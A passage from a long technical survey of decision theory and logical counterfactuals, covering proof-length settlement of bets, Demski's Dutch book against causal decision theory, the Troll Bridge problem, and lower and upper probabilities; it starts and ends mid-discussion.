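A market that posts 1/2 for each outcome every day may have the opposite problem. A trader can sell all four outcomes for 2 and never has to pay out more than 2, because any two outcomes are together worth at most 1. If the list includes an additive valuation, the four are worth 1 in total under it, so the trader gains 1 a day under that valuation. If the list includes both kinds of valuation, a market that posts the same prices every day has to keep their total strictly between 1 and 2.

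This affects consistent suppositions too. If A is consistent and rules out none of the four outcomes, no proof ever bounds any set of them, so the valuation with 1/2 everywhere stays on the list forever. Appel wanted the scheme to agree with ordinary logical induction when A is consistent. It agrees on sentences that A proves or refutes, which are worth 1 and 0. For other sentences, it adds settlements that no consistent world would produce, so a market that always posts probabilities fails the test.

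Proof lengths can also exclude the additive valuations altogether, and then any probability distribution leads to a sure loss. Take the program's original values: 0.30 for an old bill, 0.30 for a new one and 0.40 for either. Let A state that the program takes the 10 and gets exactly one of an old bill, a new bill and nothing. Suppose the shortest refutation of A takes 1,000 symbols, even with the help of sentences that are true in every row, and the others are as follows:

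| Sentence added to A | Shortest contradiction | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Old bill | 300 | 0.3 |
| New bill | 300 | 0.3 |
| Nothing | 600 | 0.6 |
| Old bill or new bill | 400 | 0.4 |
| Old bill or nothing | 700 | 0.7 |
| New bill or nothing | 700 | 0.7 |

The bounds of a sentence and its negation sum to 1. For example, "old bill" has 0.3, and its negation, "new bill or nothing", has 0.7. The values of a sentence and its negation must also sum to 1, so every sentence must be worth exactly its bound. The program's three numbers are therefore the only safe prices. A rival who posts a probability distribution will sell one share in each of the three outcomes for a total of 1 and have to pay out 1.20.

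These lengths are at least arithmetically possible. For example, there could be six separate theorems, one for each row, that each rule out only the outcomes in that row and share no steps. The shortest way to rule out every outcome would then be to combine a row with its negation, which always takes 1,000 symbols. Appel gives no example of a supposition with lengths like these, and it isn't clear how common such suppositions are.

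An additive valuation can respect every bound even when refutations share steps. Suppose each outcome has only one refutation, and the refutation of a group lists each step it needs only once. Take the outcomes in any order, and for each one count the symbols in the steps that no earlier outcome has used. These counts add up to the length of the whole refutation. The counts for a group never add up to more than the length of its own refutation, because every symbol counted for the group appears there. Dividing each count by the total therefore gives an additive valuation that respects every bound. To rule out all such valuations, the outcomes need alternative refutations, so that the shortest refutation of a pair isn't just part of the shortest refutation of all three.

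### Finding the prices

In the market the companion post describes, a theorem prover would go through all proofs in order of length and report how long it takes to reach a contradiction from each set of sentences. Suppose it finds a 100-symbol contradiction from A and φ but, after searching up to length n, finds none from A alone or from A and a sentence true in every row. Then φ is worth at most 100/n, and this bound falls as the search continues. If the prover finds a contradiction from A at 1,000 symbols, the bound stops falling at 0.1.

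The prover can therefore find every bound for an inconsistent supposition A in a finite search, because no refutation with an extra premise needs to be longer than the refutation of A itself. A trader's worst possible result under these bounds is also computable. This is a standard linear programming problem, since the trader's gain is a linear function of the values, and the values that satisfy the conditions form a convex set with finitely many flat sides.

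Each day, the market must set prices at which the combined trader can't gain under any valuation. As in ordinary logical induction, the size of each order varies continuously with the prices. For a given set of orders, call a valuation *minimal* if it gives the lowest total value to the shares the trader is betting against. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some prices are themselves a minimal valuation for the orders placed at those prices. Appel uses this theorem because there may be several minimal valuations. The trader then receives that lowest total and has to pay out at least as much under any valuation, so it can't gain.

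If the only trader always bets against the four groups of three outcomes, the cheapest valuation gives each group 1/2, and the market must price each group at 1/2. The post shows only that such prices exist and leaves their other properties for later.

### What Lemma 4 really proves

In the proof, prices must satisfy monotonicity, while values only have to satisfy the weaker propositional equivalence. To connect the two, Appel needs to show that for every permitted list of values there is a permitted list of prices in which no price exceeds the corresponding value (Lemma 4). A further post contains a long proof, which uses three auxiliary lemmas and an infinite sequence of adjustments.

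But the conditions on values already imply monotonicity, so the two sets of rules are the same. Lemma 4 becomes trivial, because the values themselves can be used as the prices. No other prices would work. If the price of φ were lower than its value, excluded middle would require the price of ¬φ to be higher than its value.

The steps of the long proof are more useful than the lemma, because they take a valuation that violates excluded middle and lower it until it no longer does. Appel needed nearly this to answer another question, whether some valuation satisfies all five conditions whenever A is propositionally consistent. Appel believed that one does, but could prove this only for the first four conditions, and asked for counterexamples or for assumptions about proof length that would help.

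There are no counterexamples if joining refutations is free. This argument isn't in Appel's posts either, but it uses the same idea of lowering values:

1. For each sentence φ, consider lists of sentences that cover it, meaning that at least one of them is true in every row where A and φ are true. Add up the proof-length bounds on each list. Let c(φ) be the lowest such total, or 1 if every total is greater than 1. A sentence that is false in every row given A gets 0, since the empty list covers it.
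2. This gives c(A) = 1. If a list covers every row where A is true, the disjunction of its sentences is one of the sentences that can help to refute A. Joining is free, so ℓ\* is at most the sum of the list's refutation lengths, and the bounds sum to at least 1.
3. The function c now satisfies every condition except possibly excluded middle. If c(φ) + c(¬φ) is greater than 1, let t = 1 − c(¬φ) and replace the value of every sentence χ with

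$$c'(\chi) = \min\big(c(\chi),\; t + c(\chi \wedge \neg\varphi)\big).$$

4. Now φ is worth t, so φ and ¬φ sum to 1. The value of A is still 1, no value has risen, and subadditivity still holds, because one can cover the part of a sentence inside φ at a cost of t, and only needs to do so once.
5. Repeat this for every other sentence and its negation. Later steps can't disturb a finished pair, because values never rise and subadditivity keeps each pair's sum at 1 or more.

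With finitely many basic sentences, there are only finitely many pairs that aren't equivalent, so the process ends with a valuation that satisfies all five conditions. A standard compactness argument extends this to infinitely many basic sentences.

Appel's conditions are consistent, but only if length is measured so that joining adds nothing to it, which is somewhat artificial. In the earlier example where joining took 50 symbols, the bounds on φ and ¬φ summed to 0.94, so no valuation could satisfy even the first and third conditions together.

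### Why should proof lengths settle a bet?

The advantage of Appel's rule over a refund is that it still gives the program information about the 10 after the program has refuted taking it. Anyone can also check a payout limit by looking for proofs. But the limits depend on the choice of axioms. Suppose a refutation of φ takes 300 symbols, a refutation of A takes 1,000, and both use the same 250-symbol proof of a lemma. The bound on φ is then 0.3. Adopting the lemma as an axiom doesn't change which theorems the system can prove, but it shortens the refutations to about 50 and 750 symbols and lowers the bound to about 0.07.

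A comment on *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* raises a similar worry, because mathematicians constantly add useful theorems to the facts they start from. The post itself mentions set theory before Russell's paradox. There was a short proof of a contradiction from the theory's axioms, but mathematicians hadn't noticed it, so they still reasoned from the axioms mostly coherently. Measuring proof length by how long a particular reasoner would take to find the proof would fit this case better, but the same bet would then have different settlement rules for different reasoners.

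Proof lengths also give very little guidance when a supposition is easy to refute. Suppose that 31 × 47 = 1,400. A short calculation refutes this, and adding the four-colour theorem or its negation doesn't make the refutation shorter. So the bounds allow any value for the four-colour theorem, including 0, even though the theorem seems unrelated to 31 × 47. The post on the earlier formula accepts a similar limitation, noting that a mathematician can say a lot about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but not about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3.

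This is less acceptable for the program. It got a sensible answer because tracing its code took 1,000 symbols and refuting "the program gets 0 dollars" took 20. If tracing the code also took 20 symbols, the second bound would be 1, and the program could again expect nothing from taking the 10. Each bill is worth the same in both cases, so the length of the trace shouldn't matter.

Tight bounds can still favour the wrong answer. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* discusses another example by Eisenstat, in which X is an arithmetical sentence that is very hard to prove or refute. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if it is false, and any other action yields 5. The agent takes action a only if it finds a short proof that doing so yields 10. It finds none, so it takes another action and gets 5.

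Suppose that the agent takes action a, and that whatever is provable in arithmetic is true. Then a short argument shows that the agent gets 10. The agent would take a only after proving that a yields 10, and whatever it proved would be true. This argument works even if X is false. On Appel's rule, "the agent gets 0" would then lead quickly to a contradiction, so a share in it would be worth almost nothing, even though action a would seem to yield 0. One commenter thought 10 was acceptable because it comes from reasoning backwards from the action to the mathematical fact that must have caused it. But an agent that reasons this way treats its choice as if it could make X true.

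Appel added the excluded-middle condition and propositional equivalence so that traders could profit from unstable or inconsistent prices; neither comes from proof lengths. Someone who prefers probabilities could add additivity in the same way wherever the bounds allow it, which would rule out the valuations with 1/2 everywhere. The market would have to give up probabilities only for suppositions like the one in the table of bills, where no additive valuation fits the bounds. Even there, one could give up the bounds instead. The price of a share in "the program gets an old bill" is supposed to measure how likely that would be if the program took the 10, and Appel gives no reason why the number of symbols in a refutation should measure this.

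## Must counterfactual expectations match conditional ones?

Appel needed a special rule to settle bets on impossible suppositions. Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, found a Dutch book that uses only ordinary bets about what an agent will do and what it will get. It works against agents that haven't yet ruled out any of their actions.

An agent can assign two different expected payoffs to the same action. Its *conditional expectation* is the payoff it calculates from its probabilities, given the information that it takes the action. Its *counterfactual expectation* is the payoff it expects it would get if it took the action, as used when it decides. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), agents should choose by conditional expectation. Under causal decision theory (CDT), in the broad sense Demski uses, they should choose by counterfactual expectation, whether the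 counterfactuals are about physical causes or about logic.

### Buying a certificate and selling it back

Suppose an agent thinks it will take action *a* with probability 0.1. Its counterfactual expectation for *a* is 10 dollars and its conditional expectation is 4. Let U be the amount it ends up getting, leaving aside any bets. In the version of the argument that Demski published in 2020, a bookie makes two offers:

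1. Before the agent decides, the bookie offers it a certificate for 0.50. If the agent takes *a*, the certificate pays 10 − U (the holder owes the difference if U is more than 10). Otherwise it pays nothing. The agent isn't choosing an action yet, so it values the certificate by its probabilities, at 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 0.60, and buys it.
2. While the agent is deciding, the bookie offers to buy the certificate back for 0.25. The agent can now take any action with or without the sale. When it considers *a*, it expects U to be 10, so the certificate seems worth 10 − 10 = 0. When it considers any other action, the certificate pays nothing. Selling therefore looks better by 0.25 whatever else the agent does.

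The agent has paid 0.50, received 0.25 and no longer has the certificate, so it is down 0.25 whichever action it takes. If the conditional expectation were the higher of the two, the bookie would use a certificate that pays U minus the counterfactual expectation. Either way, the certificate is worth

$$P(a)\,\bigl|\,E_{\text{counterfactual}}(a) - E_{\text{conditional}}(a)\,\bigr|$$

to the agent before it decides, and the bookie can extract almost all of this by charging slightly less and buying back for almost nothing.

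The bookie needs only the two expectations and the probability of *a*, all of which the agent knows too. He doesn't need to know what the agent will do. The agent learns nothing between the two offers, so it isn't changing its mind in response to new information, as the football student might when selling a share at half-time. Even if it did learn something, an agent that can foresee selling the certificate at a loss in every case shouldn't buy it.

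The same trade works for a single sentence. Let A be "the agent takes *a*", and suppose that if A is true, the certificate pays $V_A(B)$ minus the payout of a share in B. The agent then loses money unless $V_A(B) = P(B \mid A)$. If the agent's ordinary prices obey the axioms, its conditional probabilities are additive, so $V_A$ must be too.

For example, suppose the program gives probability 0.1 to taking the 10. Given that it does, its probabilities are 0.20 for an old bill, 0.20 for a new one and 0.40 for either. When it decides, it uses its usual 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Before it decides, the program values a certificate on "old" at 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.20), or one cent, but it will later give the certificate away for almost nothing. It can't avoid such losses by changing its conditional probabilities, because those must be additive and 0.30 + 0.30 is not 0.40.

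This goes further than the earlier Dutch book with refunded bets. The program could have avoided that one by quoting additive prices for conditional shares while still using 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to choose a bill.

The possible loss shrinks with the probability of the action. At the original expectations of 10 and 4, the loss is 0.60 when P(*a*) is 0.1 and 0.006 when P(*a*) is 0.001. If the agent is certain that it won't take *a*, the certificate is worth nothing from the start and there is no Dutch book.

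Demski tried to extend the argument to this case. Suppose we somehow give the agent a conditional expectation of 4 for an action *a* with probability 0. The bookie pays the agent a little to accept a certificate that pays 9 − U if the agent takes *a*. By the agent's conditional expectation, the certificate is worth 5. But when the agent considers *a*, it values the certificate at −1, so it would rather take *a* and pay 0.50 to cancel the certificate than take *a* and keep it. This preference is odd, but the agent loses nothing by it because it never takes *a*. A program that has refuted "I take the 10" is in the same position.

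### The cosmic ray again

Alex Appel objected to Demski's first version of the argument, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, using the example of the agent that goes right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. In Appel's version, going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and a cosmic ray subtracts another 1,000. The agent's counterfactual expectation for going right is −10, but its conditional expectation is −1,010.

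To exploit this, a bookie might offer a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right unharmed. But the bet makes going right worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, so the agent now goes right on purpose. Going right is no longer a sign of damage, and the gap between the two expectations disappears.

Demski replied that the bets can be too small to affect the decision. Suppose the chance of a cosmic ray is one in a million. Before deciding, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a bet that pays 2 units if the agent goes right and has been hit by a ray. Its probabilities make this bet worth about two millionths. While deciding, the agent ignores the possibility of a ray, so it sells the bet back for a tenth of a millionth, a net loss of 0.9 millionths.

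The argument doesn't determine which of the two expectations should change. Suppose going right is actually worth 5. An agent whose counterfactual expectation for it is 5 will almost always go right, so going right isn't a sign of damage, and its conditional expectation is also about 5. An agent whose counterfactual expectation is −995 will go left unless a ray hits it, so its conditional expectation is also −995. Demski's bookie can't exploit either agent, but the second keeps taking the worse path.

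### Where do the probabilities come from?

Alex Mennen objected that Demski had not explained why a deterministic agent would assign positive probability to several actions, and that the Dutch book fails under the obvious explanations.

Suppose the agent chooses its best action *b*, but exploration makes it take *a* at random 10% of the time. It chooses "*b* and sell the certificate", so it sells only when it takes *b*, in which case the certificate is worthless. When exploration makes it take *a*, it still has the certificate, which pays 6 on average. At the prices above, it loses 0.25 nine times out of ten and gains an average of 5.50 the rest of the time, for an average gain of 0.325 overall.

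We could also let the agent choose whether to sell the certificate when it explores. Mennen thought it would then keep the certificate, because its counterfactual expectation of 10 is for choosing *a* deliberately, not for ending up with *a* after trying to do something else.

Or the agent might be uncertain because it expects to learn something before it acts. Its expectations may then change between the two offers. If the certificate uses the earlier counterfactual expectation, the agent may no longer think the certificate is worthless when the second offer comes. If the certificate uses the later expectation, it pays out only when the agent takes an action that it then considers inferior. The agent knows it won't take such an action, so it doesn't buy the certificate.

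Demski agreed that the argument doesn't apply to an agent that knows what it will do. It applies to actions that still have a positive probability immediately before the decision. He thought such uncertainty was common, because an agent with a deterministic decision procedure may not have worked out the result in advance. For instance, a logical inductor usually can't tell which action will have the highest expectation.

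For exploring agents, he distinguished the agent from the theory. A decision theory should give good advice even to agents that don't always follow it. Even if exploration saves the agent from a sure loss, CDT still recommends taking *a* and selling the certificate over taking *a* and keeping it.

This reply only partly answers Mennen. It turns an argument that the agent will lose money into an argument that the theory gives bad advice. Whether the advice is bad depends on whether "taking *a*" includes taking it by accident. The Dutch book works best against an agent that doesn't know its choice because it is still calculating, and whose expectations stay the same until it finishes.

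Another commenter objected that buying the certificate might change what the agent later does. Demski again answered that the bets could be made small. He added that ordinary Dutch book arguments ignore such effects too, even though someone who bets on an election, for example, can also vote in it.

Demski also conjectured a version for agents with limited resources. If an efficient program can list a sequence of actions, and their probabilities stay above some positive number, the counterfactual expectations should converge to the conditional ones. He suggested that a lasting difference between the two also gives a patient agent a reason to try the action and see which expectation is right, unless it suspects the action could do permanent harm.

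### Extracting money from causal decision theorists

Demski's first version uses the offers in the opposite order. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts whether a man will stay or run and waits for him there. The man is equally likely to do either, and his causal expectations give him a 50% chance of survival. As part of his choice, he pays 1 for a bet that pays 3 if he survives. Once he has acted, he realises he has no chance, so he accepts 0.50 in return for paying 3 if he survives. The two payouts cancel, so he has lost 0.50.

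*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explores a similar idea. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy at most one. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate.

If the buyer takes a box, it contains money with probability 0.25, so his conditional expectation is 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25. But a causal decision theorist, in the usual sense, reasons that his choice can't affect what is already in the boxes. Since he can buy only one box, the seller must have filled at least one. The probabilities that each box contains money therefore sum to at least 1, and one of them is at least 1/2. He expects a profit of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 from that box, so he buys it.

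So far the buyer loses money only on average. To make the loss certain, the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 0.20. On Monday, the buyer treats Tuesday's choice like any other future event. He knows he will buy a box and expects to lose 0.25 on it, so he pays the 0.20. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a related argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Causal decision theorists often defend their choices by saying that one shouldn't take an option one knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that the same motivation supports a similar principle for sequences of choices. The buyer who pays the 0.20 seems to break that principle.

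The seller doesn't need to be very accurate, so she can profit even if, as a causal decision theorist might object, nobody could predict them that well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still thinks one of them is worth at least $1.05, but the box he buys contains on average 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. Anyone who has a deterministic program's code and enough computing power can predict it perfectly.

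Tossing a coin would help the buyer, but the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she sees him toss one. The buyer could also commit to the policy he would have chosen on Monday. This avoids the sure loss but doesn't stop him from buying a box when that is the only decision he faces.

Other defenders change how the buyer treats risk. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) discusses a similar problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which the sensible choice seems to be a safe option that CDT rejects. Solomon shows that CDT rejects it only if the agent is neutral about risk. A risk-averse buyer might likewise refuse both boxes. But a more accurate seller could tempt him with a larger prize. A seller who is right 99% of the time can put 99 dollars in the boxes and still make a profit on average, and few people would refuse to pay 1 dollar for what they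 consider an even chance of 99.

The analogy with logical counterfactuals is imperfect because the buyer's losses depend on someone else's prediction, whereas Demski's Dutch book needs only a gap between two of the agent's own expectations. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) gives a broader explanation, based on a puzzle about a woman who loses her memory between awakenings. It argues that CDT is vulnerable because it lets the values of outcomes the agent knows are impossible influence the decision. If this is right, a program that has proved it takes the 5 should ignore the value of the 10. But a program that found such a proof early would then have nothing to compare the 5 with.

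### Troll Bridge

If the two expectations have to agree, the simplest policy is to calculate the conditional one and use it for everything. Sam Eisenstat has an argument against this policy, which *Troll Bridge* presents as a story. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. If it crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

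The agent gives probability 1 to everything it can prove and probability 0 to everything it can refute. It follows three rules, in this order:

- If it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses.
- If it gives not crossing probability 0, it doesn't cross.
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and doesn't cross if there is a tie.

The first two rules, known as the *chicken rule*, stop a consistent agent from proving in advance what it will do, because it would then do the opposite. This blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem and prevents the ratio formula from giving 0/0. If the agent crosses because of the first rule, the troll counts that as dumb, since the agent was certain it wouldn't cross.

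Let S be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Because S has a proof, the agent is certain of S. Its conditional expectation for crossing is −10 if it has one at all, and for not crossing it is 0.
3. So the agent didn't cross because crossing had the higher expectation. It must have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0.
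4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove S. It becomes certain that crossing leads to −10, and it takes the stream.

The agent would still give up the 10 if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit, so it isn't weighing a small risk that its logic is inconsistent. Experience doesn't help either. In a version where the agent explores and the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as an experiment, a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then stop once it finds the proof.

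One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, at least for an agent that crosses only if it can prove that crossing is a good idea. To cross, such an agent would have to prove its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. The reply was that an agent shouldn't usually evaluate an action by assuming it would have to be insane to take it. A chess player who reasoned this way might reject a good move because making it would show that he had gone mad and would play terribly afterwards. He has to work out what the move would lead to before he can call it insane.

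The weak point for our purposes is step 2, where a proof that crossing leads to −10 lowers the agent's expectation for crossing to −10. The expectation must drop if the agent uses conditional probabilities and respects proofs, but it need not if the agent sets its counterfactual expectation separately.

### A permissive theory and a restrictive one

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski tries to satisfy both arguments. Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing is 10, and it stays at 10 even if S has a proof. In step 3, the agent can cross because crossing looks best, which isn't a dumb reason. The bridge stays up, so the argument no longer shows that S is true if it has a proof, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without a proof of S, the conditional expectation can also be 10. The two expectations are then equal in reality and would differ only in the imaginary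 case where S has a proof, so Demski's bookie can't exploit the agent.

One could object that ignoring a proof is a dumb reason to cross. Demski replies that a troll who blew up the bridge over an ignored proof would punish everyone who doesn't choose by conditional expectation. Agents who do choose that way never cross, so nobody could cross safely. Taking the stream would then be sensible.

Demski draws an analogy with the probability axioms, which constrain a person's beliefs without saying which beliefs are correct. He asks what the equivalent axioms for counterfactuals would be. Let C(B | A) be the sentence "if A were true, B would be true". What he calls the permissive theory has one main axiom:

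$$C(B \mid A) \wedge A \rightarrow B.$$

If the supposition turns out to be true, whatever would have been true under it must also be true. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking the action. It always takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, without a chicken rule or forced exploration, and it experiments only when the information seems worth more than what it gives up to get it. Any further axioms must be weak.

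Demski would like the counterfactuals to behave like probabilities, so that exactly one of C(B | A) and C(¬B | A) holds. But he warns that too many assumptions of this kind could make counterlogicals undefinable. For instance, if we added that every theorem holds under every supposition, a program that had proved it doesn't take the 10 couldn't suppose that it does, for the same reason that a valuation can't give 1 both to a refutable A and to every theorem.

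Giving up either the rule about theorems or the excluded-middle condition would avoid the conflict, but Troll Bridge gives an independent reason to give up the rule. With the rule, a proof of S would make S hold under the supposition that the agent crosses. Ordinary logic would then imply, under that supposition, that the agent ends up in the stream with −10. Without the rule, the counterfactuals can still obey the truth tables and have additive values.

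Demski rejects the permissive theory because it allows counterfactual expectations to differ from conditional ones, which exposes the agent to his Dutch book. Eisenstat favoured something like the permissive theory for a while but later accepted the Dutch book. Demski prefers a restrictive theory, whose extra constraints would make the two expectations converge wherever the agent gets good feedback. The constraints must not make them equal at all times, or the Troll Bridge argument would apply again. If such a theory exists, the values would become additive as the agent learns, even though no axiom requires additivity. But Demski had not constructed one, and he described the post as a snapshot of unfinished work.

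He also wanted to know whether agents using each theory would choose to keep using it, and suspected that the permissive one would do badly on this test. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results of this general kind for several versions of updateless decision theory, according to which, roughly, an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

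### Why refunded bets teach more

Under the permissive theory, traders can bet on the sentences C(B | A) directly. Demski found a case where these bets apparently don't correct bad counterfactuals. The case is a small version of Newcomb's problem, a standard test of CDT. An agent can take a big box alone or with a small box that contains 1 dollar. A perfect predictor has put 10 dollars in the big box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

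Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. There are two hypotheses about what it would get:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis: the choice can't change the contents | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| Logical hypothesis: the contents match the choice | 10 | 1 |

The logical hypothesis is right about whatever the agent actually does, so a trader who believes it should make money. Suppose p is 0.5 and the market follows the physical hypothesis. The trader pays 5 for a contract on what the agent would get from taking one box, and receives 6 for selling a contract on what it would get from taking both.

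If the agent takes one box, it gets 10 and the trader gains 5 on the first contract. But the second contract stays open. Getting 10 means the big box was full, so by the physical hypothesis the agent would have got 11 from both boxes. The second contract is now priced at 11, and the trader, who sold it for 6, is down 5 on it. The price can stay at 11 forever, because nobody will ever observe what the agent would have got from both boxes.

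| What the agent does | One-box contract | Two-box contract | Total | Total if the untaken action's bet is refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, gets 10 | +5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes both boxes, gets 1 | −5 | +5 | 0 | +5 |

With these equal stakes, the trader breaks even whatever the agent does, and the same is true for any other value of p. With refunded bets, the trader profits every time and the market learns the logical hypothesis. Demski left open whether a cleverer trader could profit without refunds.

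Eisenstat once defended the physical hypothesis here by arguing that the agent might believe the predictor rewards it for taking one box only when it does so as an experiment, a belief that no experiment could refute. But Demski wants a theory that lets an agent learn which bill is better in the five-and-ten problem by trying both, and he thinks the market's continued reliance on the physical hypothesis hinders this.

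Demski therefore considers using refunded bets to set the counterfactual values. Ordinary refunded bets don't work, because their prices follow the ratio formula, so a proof that crossing leads to −10 would bring back the Troll Bridge argument. He wants a basic bet whose price need not respond to such a proof. This means rejecting the ratio formula even where it doesn't divide by zero.

That seems to expose the agent to the earlier Dutch book against conditional prices that differ from the ratio. Demski must have hoped that the difference would never arise in practice, because the agent would never find the troublesome proof. He still expected to need the chicken rule, since the agent learns nothing from a refunded bet on an action it never takes.

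### Valuing options without valuing sentences

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, take a different approach that doesn't need a probability for every sentence. An agent faces one decision after another. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives it. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. Roughly, a rational agent has to meet two conditions:

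- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it infinitely often, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of its promises.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a reward of 1/2 and a box that contains 1 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to leave it, and 0 otherwise. A hypothesis might recommend the box and predict a reward of 1, because the box contains 1 whenever the agent leaves it. But the agent gets 0 every time it tests this hypothesis by taking the box, so it can reject the hypothesis. Another hypothesis recommends the safe option and predicts 1/2. This prediction is always correct, so the agent's estimates can't keep falling below 1/2. The estimates also can't be too high on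 average, so the agent has to take the safe option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Such agents also learn to value lotteries at their expected rewards, including lotteries that depend on digits of π too remote for them to calculate. Their estimates for bets they face repeatedly therefore become additive, but only because the agents keep trying those bets. In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent would learn about the 10 by occasionally taking it, and would never need to estimate what it would have got by taking the 10 on a day when it took the 5.

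## What if buying and selling prices may differ?

The first Dutch book against the program's values for the bills (0.30 for "old", 0.30 for "new" and 0.40 for "old or new") works only if the program buys and sells each share at the same price. If these values are its selling prices, and it will pay at most 0.10 for a share in "old" or in "new", the bookie can no longer make his trades, because the program won't buy at 0.30.

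### Two prices for one share

The statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory of such prices. The *lower probability* of a sentence is the highest price an agent will pay for a share in it. The *upper probability* is the lowest price at which the agent will sell one. Selling a share in φ for 0.80 has the same result as buying a share in ¬φ for 0.20, since either way the agent gains 0.80 if φ is false and loses 0.20 if it is true. So the two kinds of price determine each other:

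$$\overline{P}(\varphi) = 1 - \underline{P}(\neg\varphi).$$

Kerkvliet and Meester (2018), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, show how much of the classical Dutch book argument depends on having one price. Their agent accepts or refuses each bet it is offered, and has a highest buying price for everything. It also meets three conditions:

- It accepts any bet that is certain to make money.
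- If it accepts a bet, it accepts the same bet at any stake.
- If it accepts each of two bets, it accepts both together.

The last two conditions are demanding. Someone who would risk 1 euro on φ at even odds must also be willing to risk a million. Kerkvliet and Meester admit they are describing highly idealised agents.

An agent like this can't suffer a sure loss. If the bets it accepted added up to a certain loss, it would accept any positive multiple of that loss. Every other bet is the sum of some large multiple of the loss and a bet that is certain to make money. The agent would therefore accept every bet at any price, so it would have no highest buying price for anything.

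But its prices don't have to be additive. Suppose φ and ψ exclude each other, and the agent will pay up to 0.30 for a share in φ and up to 0.40 for a share in ψ. By the third condition, it will pay at least 0.70, and possibly more, for a share in φ ∨ ψ, which pays exactly what the other two pay together. Buying prices are therefore *superadditive*, meaning that the price of the disjunction is at least the sum. By the same argument, selling prices are subadditive. Additivity follows only if each sentence's buying and selling prices are equal, because the price of a disjunction then has to be both at least and at most the sum.

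The football student's 0.30, 0.40 and 0.80 are therefore safe as buying prices, and the program's numbers are safe as selling prices.

### Weights on sets of possibilities

An agent could get its two prices from a set of probability distributions, by buying at the lowest probability that any of them assigns and selling at the highest. *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation* reports that Walley's coherent buying prices correspond exactly to the closed, convex sets of distributions.

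Dempster–Shafer belief functions are a special case. They appeared earlier as the safe valuations under supervaluationism, but one can also describe them without mentioning truth, by spreading weights that sum to 1 over *sets* of possibilities instead of single ones. A weight on a set represents evidence that the correct possibility is in the set, without indicating which one it is. The lower probability of φ is the total weight of the sets where φ holds in every possibility, and its upper probability is the total weight of the sets where φ holds in at least one.

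Kerkvliet and Meester give the example of a man who claims to be a child's father. Before a DNA test, there is no evidence either way. The usual calculation often starts at fifty-fifty. They would rather give a lower probability of 0 to both "he is the father" and "he is not", because a lack of evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Now suppose someone puts weight 0.3 on φ, 0.2 on ¬φ and 0.5 on "undecided", which is the set containing both possibilities.

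| Sentence | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| ¬φ | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |

The buying prices sum to 0.5 and the selling prices to 1.5. Here is what happens if a bookie trades with her at these prices:

| Her trades | Cash at the start | Total if φ is true | Total if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys φ and ¬φ | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
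| Sells φ and ¬φ | +1.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Buys φ, sells ¬φ | +0.40 | +1.40 | −0.60 |
| Sells φ, buys ¬φ | +0.60 | −0.40 | +1.60 |

No other combination gives her a sure loss either. If φ has a probability of 0.5, each share she buys has an expected value of at least what she pays, and each share she sells has an expected value of at most what she receives. Her expected gain is never negative, so she can't lose both when φ is true and when it is false.

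The program's selling prices come from weights of 0.1 on an old bill, 0.1 on a new one, 0.2 on "old or new, undecided" and 0.6 on nothing. In the logic of paradox, the same 0.2 went to a world where the bill was both old and new. Leaving the bill's age undecided in some cases is therefore enough to produce the program's three numbers, without such an impossible bill.

Sets of distributions can also produce safe prices that aren't belief functions. In an example of Kerkvliet and Meester's, an agent considers two distributions over four outcomes. One gives 1/2 to each of the first two outcomes, and the other gives 1/4 to all four. The agent buys at the lower of the two probabilities:

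| Event | First distribution | Second distribution | Buying price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
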